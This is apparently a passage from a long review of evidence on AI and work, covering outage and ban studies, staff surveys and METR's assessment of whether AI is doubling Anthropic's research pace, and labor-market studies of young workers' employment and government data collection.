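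Short outages mostly provide evidence about the first days after AI becomes unavailable. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a registry of AI outages with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which developers run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of normal. It was at 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading, and the same operators released other kinds of code at their usual rate, so a general problem with the blockchain is unlikely to explain the drop.

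The rebound suggests that developers postponed their releases, not that they had lost the ability to write the code. Some may have been able to write it by hand but found it easier to wait. The records don't show which developers used the AI services that failed.

In Oh and colleagues' study, too, one participant postponed tasks until he or she could use AI again, and another gave up on organizing information. Others lowered their standards, for instance by sending emails in imperfect English. Oh and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that people had adapted their work to AI, not that their skills had declined. Yet all ten participants thought language models had held back their learning, and one described himself as a developer who couldn't even catch a bug. The study can't show who would have recovered, because the period without AI lasted only four days and participants knew when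 it would end.

People may also learn something from AI that they keep when it is unavailable. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. The outages were short, though, and the agents may have had easier chats during them.

Bans give people more time to adjust. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from April 1, 2023, until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the ban. Experienced developers' overall output didn't change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days. An earlier version of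 the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that software releases dropped for two days and then recovered quickly, so the result depends on what researchers count.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT reduced their measure of productivity, which combines new projects, commits and pull requests, by 6.4 percent. It also reduced developers' use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4 percent. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to detect such effects, because software takes longer to plan, write and test. Kreitmeir and Raschky also recorded only whether someone was active each day, so a developer who made three commits instead of five would have looked unaffected.

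Neither study shows what happens when people lose AI altogether. GitHub Copilot and other chatbots remained available, and people could get around the ban with a VPN, though Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that this affected their results. If only a third of the Italian developers lost a tool they had been using, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of about 19 percent for them. The studies also can't identify a lasting loss of skill, because they have no data on how people worked before ChatGPT's release.

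In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5, most of whom switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

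This result suggests that people can replace one model with another, but it doesn't show that the developers could manage without AI, because they still had it. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, hardly long enough for anyone to become dependent on it. And the merge rate was a poor way to detect a fall in quality, because authors merged 95 percent of sampled pull requests themselves.

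*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments in which researchers gave some participants AI help and then removed it. In one comparison, limited to people who had solved all three questions on a pretest, those who had used AI later solved 78 percent of the problems and skipped 7 percent, while the others solved 85 percent and skipped 5 percent. Skipping is a useful measure because it reflects willingness to try as well as ability, but the difference in skipping is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

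Cruces and colleagues found no such harm when they took AI away after their online business exercise. Participants with less education did slightly better on follow-up questions if they had used AI earlier. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so those who had used AI may have remembered what it told them. Both experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, so neither shows what happens after months of using it at work.

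An employer could run a longer test by turning AI off for a random half of its teams for a month and measuring how long similar reports take each week. If the teams without AI got faster over the month, part of their initial slowdown came from adjusting to the change. Comparing their final times with records from before the employer introduced AI would help show whether they had lost any skill. The employer would have to discourage people from saving difficult reports until AI was back on.

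### The price of a month without AI

Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That seems broadly consistent with respondents' belief that AI greatly increases the value of their work, but METR considers the evidence weak.

METR didn't know what respondents earned, so Claude Opus 4.6 estimated their salaries from their employers and locations, and METR checked only some of the estimates. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret, because employers receive much of the value of an employee's extra output. An analyst whose reports are worth twice as much with AI may not earn any more for them. People also differ in how much a given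 loss of income would hurt them.

The question was hypothetical as well. METR suggests actually taking AI away for a month with some probability. For example, researchers could ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to go without AI, then offer some of them a random amount. Anyone who had asked for less than that amount would receive the money and lose access. People would then have a reason not to exaggerate, because an analyst who would accept $1,000 but asked for $5,000 could miss out on an offer of $3,000.

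Even if people state their price truthfully, it measures how much they value AI rather than how badly they would work without it. An analyst might demand a high payment to give up AI while her colleagues kept it, because she would fall behind them, but accept far less if everyone lost it. METR also proposes asking employers what they would pay, and asking workers about other tools. The 29 percent figure would be less alarming if accountants would give up as much of their salary to keep their spreadsheets.

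## Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models could follow the last more quickly, leaving less time for testing. AI companies' safety frameworks therefore set thresholds for how much AI accelerates AI development, and crossing one is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. The evidence for this acceleration comes from the same kinds of surveys and logs used to study AI's effects on other work, but AI companies collect most of it themselves.

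### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold is for what it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

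In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Neither condition mentions how productive employees feel. Yet employees' answers have been an important part of the evidence Anthropic has cited.

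### What the staff surveys showed

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Claude Mythos included a poll of 130 people on the workplace messaging service Slack.

Small surveys are especially weak evidence that something hasn't happened. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and all 15 say no. The company could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 18 percent of its researchers would say yes.

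Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to support its argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk" because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6.

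Survey estimates of the speedup vary widely. A thread quoted on the forum LessWrong by wunan describes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x but a mean of over 3x, so a few large answers must have pulled up the mean. Kwa cites a staff survey from March 2026 with a median of 4x. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside essay posted before Anthropic announced Mythos that spring, put the speedup in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that by October, informal Slack polls, where staff voted by emoji, gave an average speedup of roughly 12x from Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

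Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as which experiments failed and how long a team waits for computing power. But the developers in METR's early 2025 trial also knew their own projects well, and they still misjudged AI's effect. Anthropic's staff have reasons both to overestimate the speedup and to underestimate it. They build the product, and many presumably own shares in the company, so a large speedup is good news for them. But crossing the threshold could mean stricter safeguards and slower releases. Colleagues can also normally see who chose which emoji on Slack, which may draw people toward the popular answer.

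METR's advice to ask about value instead of speed would keep quick but unimportant work from inflating the answers. Its advice to ask managers helps less here, because managers have the same stake in the company as other employees. METR also wants to run its survey inside AI companies, and to resurvey its own respondents to compare their forecasts with their later reports. The comparison would identify people whose forecasts are too optimistic, but not people who exaggerate by the same amount each time.

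### From faster researchers to better models

The published figures for Anthropic differ partly because they describe different things:

| Quantity | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' own speed, in informal polls | October 2026 | About 12x | Brinsa |
| Merged code per contributor per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | Kwa |
| Employees' own output, in a survey | March 2026 | 4x | Kwa |
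| A researcher's total output, counting only help from coding agents | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5x | Kwa |
| Progress of models on well-specified tasks | October 2026 | About 2x | METR |

Some of the increase in researchers' speed doesn't lead to better models, partly because people do more work of little value. Kwa lists things that METR's staff now make with AI and wouldn't have made by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Someone also redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

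Computing power is another limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a team that can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run it on. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. The 4x from the March survey would imply a speedup of 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. Yet in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described itself as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic hasn't published its method, but it must have either discounted its employees' answers or assumed that their speed matters less than the formula implies.

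Cotra works backward from a doubling in the rate of model improvement and reaches a higher requirement. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, researchers have to work nine times as fast (3² = 9).

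Cotra's own range is roughly four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak confirmation because the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. In the example above, a 12-fold speedup for researchers would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If employees overstated their speedup threefold, making the true figure 4x, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

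Neither calculation treats checking or coordination separately. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a project ten times faster, but the other 20 percent, in which people check the results and agree on what to train next, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its old time, a speedup of about 3.6. Making the first part a hundred times faster would raise the speedup only to 4.8. Running more agents doesn't remove the limit. Cotra points out that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person, so a log of agents' working hours can greatly overstate their contribution.

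Choosing what to work on may be especially hard for AI to speed up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, although their abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This fits a pattern in which AI speeds up experiments more than it improves the choice of which to run. These findings don't show how much AI speeds up research at a company, though, because researchers there can choose the question themselves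 and leave the execution to the model.

### Measuring progress directly

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids much of this uncertainty by starting with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Based on all its evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about 2 times as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

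The old trend is the counterfactual here, so the result depends on the choice of baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. Anthropic's policy also refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average over METR's baseline period. If that rate was 20 percent higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible, so anyone who relied only on released models could miss the acceleration.

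Even a clear acceleration doesn't show that AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. But Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now try far more ideas, each of which used to take a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

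Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That falls short of the "AI-attributable doubling" in the Mythos Preview card. The overall doubling could still meet the July policy, which Cotra reads as requiring a doubling overall and only a plausible case that AI is responsible.

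In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, as Brinsa notes, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, close enough that rounding matters. Anthropic considered a speedup above 2 plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

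Internal telemetry could help settle how much of the speedup comes from AI. Anthropic already monitors for signs of acceleration, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, but that evidence isn't public. The most useful records would follow an idea from proposal to finished model, showing how long it took to test, how much of that time it spent waiting for chips, and whether it made the next model better. Counting experiments wouldn't be enough, because researchers could run three times as many without finding more improvements.

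A company could also give each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early. Like other trials that compare two AI tools, this would show only what the new model added over the previous one, and a few weeks might be too short to see any improvement in the research.

### Who can check the evidence

METR has seen more of this evidence than almost anyone outside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff reviewed internal benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its earlier tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

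Readers can't retrace most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader access for evaluators on October 15. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. This should make it harder for the company to show evaluators only favorable data. The public may benefit less, because Anthropic considers compute and training information, among other things, commercially sensitive, and claims that AI is speeding up AI research depend on both.

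Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. This argument has some support. One member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Still, METR published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public one from August, which is some evidence of independence. A second evaluator with the same data could test METR's judgment. If a company withheld data from both evaluators, only someone with legal power to demand it could find out, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

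### When to treat the threshold as crossed

If a company wrongly concludes that it hasn't crossed the threshold, it may keep building more capable models without the safeguards it promised. If it wrongly concludes that it has, it pays for safeguards it didn't yet need, and people may take its next warning less seriously. It can usually undo the second mistake more easily. Let p be the probability that the company has crossed. Treating the threshold as crossed has the lower expected cost when

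p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a probability above 10 percent is enough to justify raising the alarm. METR's central estimate of about 2x suggests a probability near one half, although the baseline and attribution problems could lower it.

Calling the threshold "crossed" should therefore require a measure of progress that includes unreleased models and is near 2x, internal records that make AI a plausible main cause, and an outside evaluator who has seen both. Managers' estimates of value could add some support, but a high number from a staff poll shouldn't be enough. By this standard, the evidence from October 2026 justifies acting as if Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but doesn't prove it has.

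A finding of "not crossed" needs stronger evidence, because missing a real crossing is worse than a false alarm. A survey of 20 employees can't establish it, whatever they answer. Estimates, including the upper ends of their intervals, should be clearly below 2x under every reasonable baseline. Internal records should also show where the gains are disappearing, for example in longer waits for computing power, and an outside evaluator with the full data should agree.

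A threshold for speedup due to AI also doesn't limit the total pace of research. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached 2x.

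## Claims about jobs and labor policy

People often combine four claims about AI and work: that workers use AI, that AI does some of their tasks, that they produce more per hour, and that their pay or employment changes. Each can be true without the next, so evidence that AI speeds up work is not enough to show an effect on jobs. At the consulting firm, every analyst might use the chatbot to draft reports and finish sooner, while the firm keeps the same number of analysts at the same pay because it now sells more reports.

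| Claim | Most useful data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Workers use AI | Representative surveys of workers | How much of the work AI does |
| AI does some of their tasks | Conversation logs, ideally from several companies | Whether the whole job gets faster |
| They produce more per hour | Field experiments that measure finished work | What employers do with the gain |
| Pay or employment changes | Payroll, tax and unemployment records | Whether AI is the cause |

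A usage log can't show that someone lost a job. If a firm lays off an analyst, her account becomes inactive, as it would if she went on vacation or switched to another chatbot. If the firm decides not to advertise for a junior analyst, the person it would have hired never opens an account. The remaining analysts may use the chatbot more, but they might also do that if the firm were growing.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reported that AI is mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work." The study analyzed Claude conversations, which would look much the same whether or not firms had stopped hiring. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that usage data provide only limited information and that AI's impact will also show up in employment and productivity statistics.

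### Exposure measures

Employment records seldom show who uses AI, so researchers usually rate occupations by their "exposure" to it and compare high-rated occupations with low-rated ones. Theoretical exposure estimates how much of an occupation's work a model could speed up. In the most widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise.

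Observed exposure, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, starts from the same ratings but counts a task only if Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

Suppose analysts divide their time equally among drafting, analyzing accounts, collecting data and meeting clients. A model could halve the time for drafting and analysis on its own, and for data collection with extra software, but not for meetings. Theoretical exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 63 percent. If the logs show automated drafting, collaborative analysis and too little data collection to count, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 38 percent.

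Theoretical and observed exposure match fairly well on which tasks AI can help with, since 97 percent of observed Claude use falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. But their levels differ greatly. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the observed measure uses the theoretical ratings as a filter, so the two aren't independent. A result that holds for both is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. Any errors in the automation labels also affect observed exposure.

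Neither measure has proved a reliable predictor of employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that an occupation will grow 0.6 points less between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship. But this compares observed exposure with a forecast, and Anthropic notes that past government forecasts added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. It also cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, though most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate a decade later.

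Anthropic compared exposure with actual unemployment and found no significant increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, although the comparison could detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found no significant change in employment or unemployment over three years in occupations whose exposure rose more. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) had cited the same work as finding lower employment and higher unemployment, so the finding seems to have changed between versions. Exposure is useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many jobs they will lose.

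### Danish workers' answers and their pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links workers' own reports of whether they used AI to their official records, so it doesn't rely on exposure alone. With Statistics Denmark, the researchers surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks, in late 2023 and late 2024. Each round went to 115,000 workers and produced about 25,000 complete responses. The official records cover monthly earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

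Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But they already earned more before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings since then and found an effect close to zero, with estimates that rule out an average effect above 2 percent. They found no effect even among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. A survey alone would have suggested large gains for these people, and a single year of payroll data would have suggested that AI raised pay by 9 percent.

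The reported time savings may have been real despite this result, since 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. The savings may also have been too small to affect pay noticeably. The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the average at 3 percent of working time. If half of that reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by 1.5 percent, which the current estimates can't rule out.

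Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupations. AI may have helped them move, or people new to an occupation may find a chatbot more useful.

They also examined whether AI explains early-career workers' shrinking share of employment in the exposed Danish occupations. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, the estimates rule out an effect on this share larger than about a third of a percentage point. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged it, such an effect could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the overall decline of about 0.6 points.

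This bound covers only differences between workplaces that encouraged AI and those that didn't. If both kinds of workplace hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, the comparison would not show the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But their data end in 2024, before many workers were using agents.

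### Young workers in US payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses more recent data, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of US firms that use the payroll company ADP. The data don't include which workers or firms use AI. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not lay more of them off.

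Successive versions of the study led with figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent, but only the first two were adjusted for changes at each firm. Measured consistently, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices of method.

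The declines were concentrated in occupations where a larger share of the Claude conversations in usage logs was labeled automation. A larger share labeled augmentation wasn't associated with a similar decline. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing junior work, but the labels describe conversations and don't come from the firms in the payroll data.

### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap may instead reflect a pandemic boom in exposed occupations, followed by a return to normal. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that relative employment was back at its pre-boom level by November 2022, so the boom can explain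 only about 13 of the 30 points.

Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not suit office work. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US Census Bureau records and found that early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired less. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

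Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed from 18 points to 9. This adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, but it removes an error if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

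The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval that included zero. The sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference between the sources, but the 19 percent figure still shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

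Meng and Chen tested whether the pattern is new. In government records, they found that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to other industries and older workers. They found similar falls after the 2001 recession (about 15 percent) and the 2008–2009 recession (18 percent), which generative AI couldn't have caused. In those recessions, though, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, which doesn't seem to have happened this time.

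Studies that identify which firms adopted AI disagree about its effect on junior hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés from 65 million US workers, and Meng and Chen cite it as evidence that adopting firms slowed junior hiring. The Danish study found no such difference. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify adopters by looking for "GenAI integrator" roles, while the Danish workers reported whether their employer encouraged chatbots. A firm that hires people to build AI into its operations may be changing much more than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot.

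It is fairly well established that young Americans are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline in their employment mainly to fewer people moving into jobs from outside the workforce, not to layoffs. The evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker.

### What governments collect

Several of the new government efforts count layoffs, and others collect data on AI use. If the problem is that young people are not being hired, layoff counts will mostly miss it.

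| Data | Status | What they could help show |
|---|---|---|
| US Current Population Survey | Monthly | Changes in employment |
| Census Bureau's survey of business trends | Ongoing | Whether firms use AI |
| California's unemployment claims tracker | Launched June 2026 | Job losses in exposed occupations |
| Layoff disclosures that mention AI | Required in three states | Job losses that employers attribute to AI |
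| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 | The same, with quarterly reports |
| AI companies' data for the US Labor Department | Agreements announced August 2026 | AI use, and perhaps which tasks AI does |

None of these sources measures output per hour, and the Current Population Survey is imprecise for small groups such as young workers in one occupation.

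*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses by occupation. The first results showed no statewide increase in claims from highly exposed occupations, according to CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from the same group of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the tracker will miss many of the people most affected in the payroll study.

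The notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs have similar gaps. They leave out smaller employers, remote workers and independent contractors, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026), a review for the research organization Equitable Growth. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes disclosures that add the employer's own explanation, which is a form of self-report. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than falling sales, or it may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

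The same problem affects the count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. By the end of November 2026, employers had attributed 142,393 US job cuts that year to AI, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. AI may have eliminated more jobs, or employers may have become more willing to cite it as a reason.

The Senate bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforces every quarter. It was still in committee when FedScoop, a government technology news site, covered it in 2026. Reports on positions that employers chose not to fill could provide rare evidence about jobs that were never advertised. But an employer would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI, which may be as hard as estimating how long a document would have taken to write without it.

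Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have agreed to share data with the department. The acting labor secretary said the data would supplement official statistics, according to HR Brew. The department is also building an AI Workforce Research Hub with the main US statistical agencies, and FedScoop reports that recruiting private companies with useful data is a priority. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had proposed that the hub obtain anonymized usage statistics from AI developers. Anthropic has made a similar agreement with Australia, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic signs Australian government AI deal, will share usage data*.

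Data from several companies would cover more of the market than one company's logs, but the same person could still appear in it several times. The data would help far more with claims about jobs if statistical agencies could link AI use to payroll or tax records, at least for firms that consented.

### Evidence for three policy decisions

A government deciding whom to retrain could use observed exposure to make a first list of occupations. It would then need payroll or tax records to see where hiring has fallen, for which age groups, and what happens to the people who leave. Exposure alone could direct help to the wrong people, since workers in the most exposed occupations earned 47 percent more on average than those with no observed exposure. Steering people away from exposed jobs could also be a mistake, since AI users in Denmark who changed occupations tended to move into more exposed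 ones that paid better. The government would also need a randomized trial of the training, because none of these records shows whether a course helps.

Forecasts of public savings need evidence about budgets as well as time:

saving per employee = staff cost × share of time saved × share of that time that reduces paid hours − cost of the AI

Suppose an employee costs £50,000 a year and AI saves 5 percent of her time, close to what the UK business department's Copilot diary implied after its adjustments. If the department can turn a fifth of the saved time into unfilled posts, and the AI costs £250, the saving is £50,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 − £250 = £250. Multiplying only the staff cost by the time saved would give £2,500, ten times as much. The minimum evidence for claiming a saving is therefore a field experiment in similar offices that measures time and errors, followed by a comparison of staffing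 and spending in offices with and without the AI. If employees use the extra time to answer the public's letters sooner, that is a real benefit, but it doesn't reduce government spending.

Early detection of displacement requires monthly payroll data by age and occupation that separate hiring from departures, because a large decline among young workers could barely change national totals. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of employees, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1 percent of employment in the sample. Researchers can use usage logs to help choose which occupations to watch, and a representative survey or tax register to check whether a decline extends beyond one payroll company's clients. They should also fix the baseline in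 advance and compare any decline with those after earlier recessions.

A decline that passes these checks would justify a closer look even without proof that AI caused it. To establish the cause, Meng and Chen recommend linking employer-level records of recruitment, replacement and departures to AI use measured before those decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make that link because ADP's data don't identify firms. A statistical agency could make it by surveying employers about AI every year and matching their answers to their existing payroll tax reports.
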